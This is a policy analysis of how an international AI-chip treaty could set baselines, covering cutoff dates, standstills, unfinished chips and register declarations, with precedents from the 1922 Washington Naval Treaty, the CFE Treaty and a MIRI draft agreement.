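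Buying a chip before 19 November does not exempt its later uses. If a data centre lawfully imported chips in 2024 and starts renting them to restricted customers in 2027, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, operator or other party making the transfer to get a licence at that point. The exception is commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media.

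Lawyers disagree about what the law was before the rule. BIS presents the new control as a logical extension of existing ones. Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres were therefore free to serve these customers until now. If so, the rule newly burdens businesses that relied on the government's advice, though the 90 days look more like leniency if some of the deployments were already unlawful. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the text.

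A similar argument had broken out in the spring over chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some in the industry were unsure whether an older licence requirement for these sales still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that the requirement still applied, and had since 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the number of chips sold this way during that year does not seem to be publicly known.

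BIS did not try to undo those sales. It said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules could keep using and servicing the chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Still, a single government interpreting its own regulations had left a year of purchases in doubt. Rival governments would have more reason to disagree about a treaty, so the text should give the cutoff as a calendar date rather than an event they could argue about.

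### Objections to a date in the past

States can agree to a backward-looking cutoff date, although international law has a presumption against retroactive treaties. Under article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally bind a state in relation to acts or situations that ended before it took effect for that state. Owning chips, however, is a situation that continues. A cap would limit what owners may keep in the future without making their past purchases illegal, and the cutoff date would only decide whether a purchase earns an allowance. Companies might still have claims against their own governments under domestic law, so some governments would probably have to pay compensation.

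Missing records are a more practical problem, because inspectors cannot visit a data centre as it was last year. They can count what is there now and work backwards:

stock on the cutoff date = stock now − chips acquired since + chips retired or sold since

Suppose inspectors find 2.6 million H100-equivalents in Party B, which has acquired 900,000 and retired 300,000 since the cutoff. Its baseline, the amount it held at the cutoff, is therefore 2 million. If Party B hides 200,000 of the purchases, inspectors will calculate a baseline of 2.2 million. To detect this, they would need the sellers' records as well as the buyer's. Checking both is feasible for chips from the few big designers, but much harder where a state makes its own chips and controls both sets of records.

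The most serious of the three objections is that the date punishes lawful purchases. A company may have ordered chips long before anyone mentioned a treaty, because its business was growing. Negotiators could let such companies use late chips for a limited time without earning an allowance, much as BIS gave data centres 90 days. That would reduce the harm, but it works only if late purchases are a modest part of the total. At recent growth rates, chips sold in the last six months make up 37% of all those sold to date. Fishery councils can set cutoffs many years in the past because fishing fleets grow much more slowly, but a treaty that backdated its cutoff by a year would deny an allowance to most of the world's chips.

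### Standstills during the talks

A standstill is a promise not to change the situation while negotiations continue. Governments made one in 1986 at Punta del Este, when they opened the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. They agreed not to take trade measures that would improve their negotiating positions. Governments negotiating a chip treaty could make almost the same promise.

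In its weak form, an interim agreement would let parties keep buying chips, but none of the new chips would raise a baseline. This needs no inspection until the treaty is ready, and it removes the incentive to stockpile chips for a higher baseline. It doesn't stop ordinary growth, so after a year of talks the parties could have far more chips than their allowances would permit, and they would be tempted to move the cutoff date instead of giving up the excess.

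In the strong form, parties stop buying or limit purchases to an agreed amount. This keeps the problem from growing, but somebody has to verify compliance before the treaty has inspectors. Outside estimates with a twofold margin of error would miss all but the largest violations. Sales reports from the main designers would be better evidence, at least for countries that import their chips.

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows a risk of the strong form, a complete halt during negotiations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, without any agreed inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and the United States followed within weeks. A country could likewise prepare buildings and power supplies during a chip standstill, then order chips the day it ended. A complete halt also gives the leading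 party a reason to prolong talks, because it protects that party's lead. A short standstill that the parties must renew would limit both dangers.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. A huge chip purchase might breach this obligation, but lawyers could argue for years about how large the purchase would have to be, so an explicit numerical limit would be much safer.

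### A procedure for choosing the date

1. **Decide whether holdings will earn an allowance.** If every party gets the same cap, or one that depends on population, buying more chips cannot raise it. The date then matters much less, and signature is the simplest choice.

2. **If holdings will count, announce a date on the day talks become public.** The end of the previous calendar quarter is a good candidate, because many companies close their books then. At recent growth rates it would exclude at most about 20% of the chips sold so far. Going back further catches more early stockpiling but also many more ordinary purchases.

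3. **Start the record-keeping the same day.** Governments should order owners and sellers to preserve invoices, delivery records and lists of installed chips. If a party has no usable records for the chosen date, inspectors can count its chips immediately and work back over a few months, which is much easier than working back over years.

4. **Agree on a standstill.** The weak form should begin with the announcement, since it needs only a promise about what will count. A numerical limit on purchases can follow once the parties have a way to check it, with an expiry date a few months ahead.

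5. **Give compliance its own deadline.** The cutoff date settles what earns an allowance, while owners may need months after entry into force to remove or sell the excess.

6. **Decide in advance what happens if talks drag on.** After two years at recent growth rates, only 16% of the chips sold would predate the cutoff, and pressure to move it would be intense. If buyers expect it to move, they will stockpile for the new date. Negotiators could instead keep the date and raise every party's baseline by a fixed percentage for each six months of delay. Parties would get room to grow, but nobody could get more of it by buying more chips.

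## Chips ordered or unfinished at signing, and the warships of 1922

On any cutoff date, many chips will be unfinished or not yet in use, such as half-processed silicon in a factory or chips in a finished building that has no power. Naval negotiators had a similar problem in 1921, when the United States, Britain and Japan had 34 large warships under construction or planned. The three countries gave up most of those ships in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, but only after a long argument over one that Japan said it had already finished.

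### How half-built battleships counted

The conference opened on 12 November 1921. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships for at least ten years. Most navies then measured their strength by these ships, which were battleships and battle cruisers. Under the proposal, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the United States would scrap 15 unfinished ships on which it had spent more than $330 million. Some were over 80% complete. Britain would give up four ships, and Japan would scrap seven and cancel eight more.

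Japan's eight cancelled ships existed only as plans. Of the seven it had to scrap, one had been launched, according to the proposal, and shipyards were building four. For the other two, the yards had collected material but had not begun the hulls. The proposal still credited Japan with giving up the full tonnage of those two, and Britain with giving up 172,000 tons for four ships that no yard had started.

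Britain probably never intended to build its four ships. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain formalised the orders a few weeks before the conference only to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury had no intention of paying for the ships. A chip buyer could create the same kind of leverage by placing a huge order that it was free to cancel.

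Hughes also needed to measure each navy's existing strength. His experts included unfinished ships in proportion to the work done, so a ship 50% complete counted for half its tonnage, according to a press report of 19 November in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. By that rule, a 32,600-ton battleship 60% complete would add 19,560 tons to its navy's strength.

This method favoured the United States, which had the most ships under construction. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes said the method put the ratio of American to Japanese strength nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6. He said he had offered 10 to 6 to be generous. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, wanted slightly more than 60% of American strength, but the United States, Britain and Japan settled on a ratio of 5:5:3.

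The unfinished American ships raised the country's measured strength even though Hughes was offering to scrap them. Chip negotiators could likewise count chips on order when they work out each party's share, and still forbid the party to take delivery.

### The dispute over Mutsu

Hughes's proposal described the battleship *Mutsu* as launched, which means that her hull was in the water. Ships are often launched long before they can fight, but Japan had commissioned *Mutsu* on 24 October, nineteen days before the conference opened. Japanese newspapers argued that she was therefore in the same position as a finished American battleship that Hughes proposed to keep. According to Hansard (1921), the record of British parliamentary debates, the British government had expected her to be complete by the middle of 1921, so a claim that she was ready by October was at least plausible.

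*Mutsu* was also popular in Japan, where schoolchildren had donated money to help build her. In December Japan accepted the 5:5:3 ratio unconditionally, but Kato pleaded to keep the ship because people at home felt so strongly about her, according to a later report in Papers Past.

The other two governments minded because *Mutsu* was so modern. Navies had learned so much from the Battle of Jutland in 1916 that they valued ships designed after it far more than older ones of the same weight. With *Mutsu*, Japan would have two such ships. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that the United States had then insisted on finishing two modern ships of its own, which left Britain "no alternative" but to build two if it was to keep its place in the ratio (Hansard, 1922).

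| Country | Hughes's proposal | Final treaty | Older ships given up in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Scrap *Mutsu* | Keep *Mutsu* | *Settsu* |
| United States | Scrap all 15 unfinished ships | Finish *Colorado* and *West Virginia* | *North Dakota* and *Delaware* |
| Britain | Give up four new ships | Build two others, *Nelson* and *Rodney* | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion* |

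Britain's chief delegate, Arthur Balfour, first asked to build two of the four ships that Britain had offered to give up. These averaged 43,000 tons by the proposal's figures, and Hughes insisted on a limit of 35,000. Hughes had meant to finish *Washington* instead of *West Virginia*, but later suggested completing whichever ship had cost the most so far. *West Virginia* was launched a week into the conference, when $15 million had been spent on it and $10 million was still to be paid. The US Navy sank the unfinished *Washington* as a target in 1924.

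One disputed ship led to five modern battleships that Hughes had not planned for, totalling about 169,000 tons, though seven older ships were given up in return. A clear definition of "finished" would have settled whether *Mutsu* counted as an existing ship on 12 November. It would probably not have prevented the rest of the bargain, because the Americans and British objected to the ship's quality, which tonnage did not measure. A chip treaty might have the same problem, since chips that are ordered or unfinished are usually the newest designs, and counting in H100-equivalents captures only part of the difference between them and older chips.

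The negotiators never defined completion. Instead, the final text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name the 70 existing capital ships that the five parties, including France and Italy, could keep. A list leaves much less to dispute than a definition. A chip treaty could also name the largest data centres under construction, but it would need a general rule for millions of individual chips.

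### Hulls that became aircraft carriers

The treaty limited most aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons each. Article IX let each country build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total tonnage limit for carriers. It also let countries make these two from capital ships that they would otherwise have had to scrap, with the stated purpose of saving money.

The United States converted two unfinished battle cruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battle cruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked *Amagi* in September 1923, and the battleship *Kaga* replaced it.

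| Country | Carrier limit in Hughes's proposal (tons) | Carrier limit in the treaty (tons) | Share of the treaty limit used by two 33,000-ton ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80,000 | 135,000 | 49% |
| Britain | 80,000 | 135,000 | 49% |
| Japan | 48,000 | 81,000 | 81% |

Under Hughes's original limits, two carriers of that size would have exceeded Japan's whole allowance and taken up most of America's. France and Italy got 60,000 tons each, which was too little for two such ships. Article VIII also classed every carrier built or under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, so its owner could replace it at any age, whereas a capital ship normally had to be twenty years old before its owner could replace it.

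Carriers turned out to matter more than battleships in the Second World War, and *Akagi* and *Kaga* both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the US Navy's history of the treaty, the agreement encouraged countries, perhaps unintentionally, to convert hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. That is a weaker claim than saying the treaty steered navies towards carriers.

The milder claim seems right. Without the treaty, the four ships would presumably have been finished with heavy guns, as designed. Instead, both navies had large carriers to practise with by the late 1920s. But interest in carriers was older than the treaty, since Hughes's first proposal already included an allowance for them. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, argues that the British Cabinet accepted the limits because it no longer believed that battleships would decide naval wars. The treaty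 also capped carriers. It probably brought large ones into service sooner, though nobody can say how many the navies would have built without it.

### When a chip counts as finished

A chip goes through several stages between being ordered and being used. A factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that can hold about sixty processors the size of an H100, and takes months to process it. Another plant then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory and tests the result. An assembler builds the packaged chips into servers, often eight to a server, and ships them to a data centre, where they may have to wait for electricity.

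| Stage | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Contract and deposit | The buyer may be free to cancel |
| Wafer started | Factory log, and the patterns used to print the chip | Nobody knows yet how many processors will work |
| Packaged with memory | Test results and serial numbers | A state that packages its own chips controls the records |
| Server assembled | List matching chips to servers | Someone can take the chips out again |
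| In transit | Customs papers, shipping documents and a sealed container | The seller can redirect the shipment |
| Installed without power | Inspectors' count and electricity meter readings | The owner may be able to connect it within days |

Any of these stages could serve as the test of completion. Counting signed orders would encourage states to claim chips that exist only on paper, like the warships in the programme Britain brought to Washington. A wafer count is harder to fake, but inspectors would have to estimate how many working chips each wafer will produce.

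At the other extreme, a treaty could count only chips that are running. Inspectors can check this on site by watching the chips draw power and complete a set calculation. But this rule would exclude millions of delivered chips that owners could soon switch on, and it would favor whoever could get power connected fastest. If the treaty instead counted chips on delivery, a storm or a customs delay could change a party's baseline.

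Packaging looks like the best dividing line. Packaging turns a processor into a usable AI chip with a serial number, and nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Inspectors could also compare the packaging company's records with the buyer's declaration. Those records would be less useful for a country that packages its own chips, where inspectors would need access to the plants.

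A party could get around this test by stockpiling unpackaged processors and memory, as Chinese companies did with memory in 2024, and packaging them later. Hughes's proposal would have prevented the naval equivalent by banning countries from making hulls, engines or guns for a replacement ship before they authorised the ship itself. The final treaty contains no such ban. A chip treaty should at least require parties to declare their stocks of unpackaged processors and high-bandwidth memory.

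Negotiators must also decide which country's total includes a chip that is ordered or unfinished. A factory in Taiwan might make a chip for an American company that plans to install it in Malaysia. The Washington treaty's size limits applied to ships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party, which covered the customer, the builder and the place of construction. That wording works for a ban on oversized ships, but under a cap on each country's total, it would count the same chip two or three times.

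If a chip treaty counts installed chips by location, the simplest rule is to assign each chip that is unfinished or in transit to the country where its buyer has declared it will go. An arrival deadline, like the 30 days that the American remote-access rule allowed for shipments in transit, would discourage buyers from declaring false destinations. The country where the chip was made might still be tempted to keep it in a crisis. Article XVII of the Washington treaty barred a party at war from using warships it was building for another country, and a chip treaty could include a similar rule.

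### Party A's 3 million chips on order

Suppose Party A has 10 million H100-equivalents running on the cutoff date and another 3 million on order. The table divides the order by stage and, for each stage, shows A's baseline if chips at that stage or later count.

| Stage on the cutoff date | H100-equivalents at this stage | A's baseline if this stage is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, no work begun | 800,000 | 13.0 million |
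| Wafer started | 700,000 | 12.2 million |
| Packaged with memory | 400,000 | 11.5 million |
| Server assembled | 300,000 | 11.1 million |
| In transit | 200,000 | 10.8 million |
| Installed without power | 600,000 | 10.6 million |

If only running chips count, Party A's baseline is 10 million. The choice of test can therefore change that baseline by 3 million chips, one and a half times as many as Party B owns.

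Negotiators could instead give partial credit, as Hughes's experts did for ships. Suppose a chip earns nothing when ordered, 25% once its wafer is started, 50% once packaged, 75% in a server or in transit, and 90% when installed without power. In millions, A's credit is

0.7 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.29

and its baseline is 11.29 million. The percentages are invented, and real parties would fight over them. The advantage is that rushing work gains less. If A hurried the 700,000 chips at the wafer stage through packaging just before the cutoff, it would gain 700,000 under a strict packaging test but only 175,000 with partial credit.

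Counting the pipeline can hurt B even if the treaty adds no chips to the world's total. Suppose A and B agree to hold 12 million between them and to divide this by measured strength. Without the pipeline, A gets 10 million and B gets 2 million, so both keep what they have. If all of A's orders count and B has none, the ratio becomes 13 to 2. A then gets 10.4 million and B gets 1.6 million:

12 × 13/15 = 10.4  
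12 × 2/15 = 1.6

B would have to switch off 400,000 chips while A installed 400,000 new ones. If B had 600,000 on order, the ratio would return to 5 to 1 and B would lose nothing. Each party would therefore want to know the size of the other's orders before agreeing to count them. Agreements can count unfinished weapons, as SALT I did in 1972 with missile launchers under construction, but the parties need to trust the figures.

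Cancelling the excess would also be expensive. At the $30,000 a chip used in the earlier examples, A's order is worth $90 billion. Unlike a half-built battleship, an unwanted chip is easy to sell. That reduces A's loss, but it also means the chips may simply go to another buyer if A cancels. The Washington treaty banned parties from transferring warships to foreign navies. A chip treaty could allow sales between parties if the buyer had room under its own cap, and place restrictions on sales to countries outside the treaty.

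### Converting a training cluster

Negotiators could also let a party keep surplus chips if it used them only for permitted work. A training cluster is a large group of chips joined by a fast network to work on one job. Its owner might agree to stop training new models on it and only run finished ones, for instance to answer customers' questions. This would keep expensive hardware from being scrapped, as Article IX did with warships, but the owner could reverse the change far more easily.

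American shipyards spent about five years turning *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into carriers. Turning them back would have taken years in a dockyard, in plain view. Even smaller changes took a long time to undo. After a later naval treaty, Japan removed armour and a gun turret from the battleship *Hiei* and used her for training. When the treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan took about three years to restore her.

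The owner of a cluster, by contrast, can stop one program and start another within hours, and the building and chips look the same afterwards. Inspectors who watched the software would still have trouble telling training from serving customers, because running a model can be part of training one. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, which looks much like serving customers. A grader then scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model.

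The Washington negotiators relied on physical changes. A carrier converted under Article IX could have no more than eight guns above 6 inches in calibre, and none above 8 inches. France and Italy could each keep two old battleships as training ships, but only after destroying their conning towers, the armoured posts from which officers commanded in battle. The nearest equivalent for a cluster is to remove the fast network between servers. Each server could still run many models, though the largest may need several servers working closely together. Inspectors could look for cables and switches, and rebuilding the network would take new parts and probably weeks of work. Removing the network would slow a return to training but not rule it out, because researchers have trained models over ordinary internet connections, although mostly much smaller ones than the leading companies build.

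Running models may also turn out to be the most important use of AI chips, as carriers turned out to be the most important warships. The world's capacity to run AI agents is already growing faster than its total computing capacity. If a treaty restricted training but let converted clusters run any number of agents, owners would have a strong reason to invest in running agents.

Article IX offers a partial answer, because it counted converted hulls in full towards the limit on carriers. A chip treaty could set a similar second limit for clusters that only run finished models. Suppose A's main cap is 10 million chips and this second limit is 1 million. Of its 1.5 million packaged but idle chips, A could install 1 million for permitted work and would have to sell or store the other 500,000. If A then broke the treaty by training on the converted chips, it would have 11 million chips for training,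 10% more than the main cap allows. B could take that figure into account before it signed.

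## Making the baseline declaration

Once negotiators have agreed on a cutoff date and on when a chip counts as finished, each party has to tell the others what it holds and where. The most detailed precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed on 19 November 1990. They exchanged lists of their weapons when they signed, then spent almost seven months arguing about what the Soviet Union had left out.

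### What the CFE states declared

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited five categories of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each state had to declare what it held on the day of signature. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required national totals by type and then a breakdown by unit, usually down to the brigade or regiment, with the coordinates of each base. States also had to list storage depots, repair units and training schools.

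States also had to report some equipment outside the limits, including vehicles that merely looked like limited ones, weapons awaiting scrapping, and weapons belonging to internal security forces. If an army emptied a declared site but kept using it, the site stayed on the list for three years. When a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10% or more, the state had five days to notify the other parties.

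States had 90 days after signature to correct their data, and the corrected figures still had to describe the day of signature. They sent new data 30 days after the treaty took effect in July 1992, and again every December. Inspectors had the first 120 days to check the baseline, when states had to accept more frequent inspections than they would later, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*. Britain expected to receive about 30 inspections and carry out about as many (Hansard 1992). NATO members planned 251 inspections in the eastern states, or just over two a day.

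### What the Soviet Union left out

The Soviet figures looked far too low. The Soviet Union declared less than half of what it had held in the same area in 1988:

| Category | Held in July 1988 | Declared in November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals, January 1989 to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 |
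| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 57,300 |

American officials first told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing. But the Soviet army had been leaving Eastern Europe and sending its equipment beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Those moves account for about three quarters of the fall in Soviet equipment inside the treaty area. The Soviet foreign minister had listed them in a letter to Washington five weeks before the treaty was signed. By January 1991, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items, at most about 5% of the Soviet total.

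The moves were legal because no state had yet signed the treaty. A British minister told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpile was "not illegal under the treaty" but could become a threat just outside the treaty area (Hansard (1991)).

The Soviet Union had also transferred army weapons to its naval infantry and to a new coastal defence force, and it argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. Its first declaration left out 6,289 items held by these forces and a few other organisations, according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. In February 1991 it accepted that some of these items counted but still left out almost 5,500. The other 21 signatories rejected this, and the United States refused to start ratification.

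Reassigning the weapons also reduced the number of inspections. Each state's inspection quota depended on how many of its units and sites were open to routine inspection, and the Soviet count of these fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Naval units did not count towards the quota, even where the treaty limited their tanks.

Some equipment that the Soviet Union said it had destroyed before signing the CFE treaty apparently still existed. A press report, *Moscow's CFE Data Proves to Be False*, quotes a senior CIA analyst who told a Senate hearing that there were 800 to 1,000 such pieces. A CIA official said this might have been deliberate deception but also offered another explanation.

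Another dispute began after inspections started. The negotiators had agreed that inspectors could see a whole base except areas belonging only to a unit they had not chosen to inspect. In August 1992 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine began to declare each unit as a separate site, using internal roads as boundaries. One dormitory was half in one site and half in another. According to *Declared Site Access*, inspectors now had to name the unit when they entered the country, up to nine hours before they reached it, which gave its commander time to move tanks across the road. American inspectors filed eight formal complaints. Russia corrected its site diagrams that December, but Belarus and Ukraine did not follow.

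### The settlement of 14 June 1991

The signatories settled the naval dispute at a special conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. Moscow could leave the weapons where they were if it got rid of an equal number of others. The numbers come from the *CFE Statements* made that day:

| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Reduce other holdings by the same number |
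| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Reduce other holdings by the same number |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Outside the treaty's limits, but with a separate cap |

The additional reductions came to 3,738 items. Neither Washington nor Moscow had to give up its reading of the treaty, and the drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty limited the naval weapons. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American commentary on the settlement, regards as most important the sentence providing that all land-based equipment in the five categories would from then on count "irrespective of assignment", unless the texts specifically exempted it.

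The Soviet Union made a weaker promise about the weapons beyond the Urals. It pledged to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of them by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. Other states could watch by satellite but had no right to inspect. Six weeks before the deadline, Russia announced that it could not afford to finish on time, and the parties later accepted a new deadline of 2000.

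### Article V of the MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025. Article V requires governments to gather their AI chips in facilities open to inspection and list them in a register, so that inspectors can monitor how owners use the chips.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be declared. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their servers, or if they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each come to exactly 16 and need not be declared, but three in one building would have to be.

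Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that few chips cannot do much prohibited training. At half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, the level at which training is banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must send its register to a Coalition Technical Body, which answers to a council led by the United States and China. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties must update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, even within their own country, they must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

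*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same Article V. It assigns monitoring to an international agency, which can observe transfers, but transfers don't need its approval. Scher and colleagues leave monitoring to the parties, with the technical body coordinating. Rival governments might trust this arrangement more, though it would suit smaller states less well because they have fewer inspectors.

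Article V sets a deadline for the register but doesn't specify the date its contents must describe, which is a serious omission for a baseline. At recent growth rates, the total number of chips sold would rise by about 35% in 120 days, so parties reporting on the first and last days would be describing quite different stocks. The CFE protocol avoided this by attaching a date to every set of data. It also had states exchange data at signature, which gave them twenty months to find and argue over problems before the treaty took effect. A chip treaty should adopt both practices.

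### Whether the draft would close the CFE's loopholes

Each way of getting around the CFE declaration has a counterpart for chips, and the MIRI draft has a clause that addresses it:

| CFE problem | Chip counterpart | Clause in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weapons beyond the Urals before signature | Shipping chips to a country outside the treaty | Article V requires notice and approval for transfers. Article VI presumes refusal if the recipient is outside the treaty |
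| Reassigning army weapons to naval units | Relabelling chips as military or non-AI | Article V covers every cluster in a party's jurisdiction. Article II includes other hardware that owners could repurpose for AI |
| Redrawing one base as several sites | Splitting a cluster into groups of 16 or fewer | Article V bans splitting clusters or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring |
| Reporting weapons as destroyed when they still existed | Writing off working chips as scrap | Article V counts broken chips as working until the technical body coordinates certification of their destruction |

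**Moving chips abroad** is the problem the draft handles worst, because its transfer rules begin only when the agreement takes effect. The Soviet Union moved its weapons during the 22 months before signature. A chip treaty should therefore require parties to declare every chip they have sent abroad since the cutoff date, with its destination. This matters more for chips than it did for tanks, because a chip in a data centre abroad can serve its owner almost as well as one at home. A tank in Siberia was a long way from Germany, and by 1995 a Russian general could say that weather and neglect had made the stored weapons useless.

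The draft handles **relabelling** better. It has no exemption for military clusters, and it names "every supercomputer" as an example of what counts, whether or not the owner uses it for AI. This works much like the "irrespective of assignment" rule of 1991. But the draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, and the CFE shows that definitions can cause trouble. In September 1992 Russian inspectors argued that American ambulances built on the M-113 armoured personnel carrier were still personnel carriers, because soldiers could quickly remove the medical fittings. The Americans pointed to the red crosses and stretchers, and the inspectors recorded a dispute.

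The 1991 settlement let the Soviet Union remove 753 armoured vehicles from the count by modifying them, mainly by replacing the seats along one side with welded ammunition racks. States still had to report the modified vehicles, so other states knew where they were. A chip treaty could similarly require states to list powerful graphics cards and scientific processors in the register, even if they did not count towards the cap.

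**Splitting** would be impractical for a whole national stock. Party B would need 125,000 separate locations to hide 2 million H100s in groups of 16, but only 1,250 to hide 1% of them, or 20,000 chips. If those 20,000 chips could work together at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would reach the banned 10^24 operations in about a day and a half. They would be much slower over ordinary internet connections, and the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites. Under the definition, chips that work together over a network form one cluster wherever they are, so the ban on splitting is clear enough, but a breach would be difficult to detect.

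**Counting broken chips as working** makes sense for the MIRI draft because it stops owners from removing chips from the count by calling them scrap. Under a cap based on existing holdings, the same rule could reward hoarding broken chips. Suppose Party A has 10 million working chips and a warehouse holding 2 million broken ones it retired last year. If the treaty counts them all, A's baseline rises to 12 million, and A can later replace the broken chips with new ones. A treaty could avoid this by listing broken chips for tracking but leaving them out of the allowance.

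This reflects a broader difference from the CFE, where states gained by declaring too little. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks and could keep 13,150, so it had to get rid of about 7,500. Each tank missing from the declaration was one fewer to destroy. Under a freeze on chips, a party can gain by declaring too much. If Party B has 2 million chips but declares 2.2 million, it can buy another 200,000 later. If it hides 200,000 instead, its allowance falls to 1.8 million and its total stays at 2 million, though the hidden chips escape monitoring. Under an equal cap of 1.5 million, B would gain by declaring too little, as states did under the CFE. By hiding 200,000 chips, it would have to give up only 300,000 instead of 500,000.

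Inspectors have to check that the declared chips exist and look for undeclared ones. Which check matters more depends on how the treaty sets allowances based on holdings.

### A sample register entry

The entry below describes an invented data centre in Party B. An American company owns it, and a local company runs it.

| Field | Sample entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the information | The cutoff date | CFE |
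| Location | Coordinates, street address, and a diagram out to the perimeter fence | Article V; diagram from CFE practice |
| Type and quantity | 8,192 Nvidia H100s | Article V |
| Capacity | 8,192 H100-equivalents, or about 130 million units of total processing performance | Addition |
| Serial numbers | One for each chip, matched to its server | Article V; matching is an addition |
| Interconnects | Eight chips to a server; servers joined at 400 gigabits per second per chip | Article V |
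| Condition | 8,000 installed in 1,000 servers, 128 spare, 64 broken | Addition |
| Owner, operator and large customers | American cloud company; local operator; two customers with more than 760 H100s each | Addition |
| Movements since the last entry | 256 chips received from another declared site | CFE |

Serial numbers make it much easier to catch a party that declares chips it does not have. Suppose 10% of the chips on B's register do not exist. If inspectors pick *n* serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that B can produce them all is 0.9^*n*, which is below 1% with 44 picks. If only 1% of the chips do not exist, inspectors need 459 picks to bring that chance below 1%.

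If all of B's sites were the size of the sample site, it would have about 244 of them. Inspectors would have to visit about 40 sites to check 44 chips picked at random, and about 207 to check 459. NATO planned more inspections than that in the CFE's 120-day baseline period, so the workload looks manageable. Inspectors must read the numbers from the hardware themselves, since an operator could write software that reports false ones. The test also can't detect chips that B left off the register.

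### Rented, leased and foreign-hosted chips

Article V makes each party responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction" and has no separate rule for rented chips. Jurisdiction is clear when a data centre is on home soil and has a local owner. But a government also has some authority over its companies abroad, so the United States and Malaysia might both declare an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, or each might leave it to the other.

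The CFE Treaty assigned weapons to the state that owned them, so the United States declared 5,904 tanks in Europe although none of its territory lay in the treaty area. Where a site held only a visiting army's weapons, the *Protocol on Inspection* gave that army's state the rights and duties of the inspected state. This caused some friction with the hosts. Turkey and Portugal, for example, kept American liaison officers away from the places where foreign inspectors arrived. Owners could also lose track of what they had abroad. When inspectors came to a base in Belgium, six American fighter aircraft there were missing from the American databases.

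Chips are much harder to move than aircraft, so they suit the opposite arrangement, in which the host country declares them and the owner's government files a matching list. The duties could look like this:

| Situation | Who files the main entry | Who files a matching report |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Party B rents chips that are in Party A | A | B, for large rentals |
| A company from Party A owns a data centre in Party C | C | A |
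| A bank in Party A leases chips to a company that runs them in Party B | B | A |
| Party A's military runs chips at its base in Party C | A | C, for the location only |
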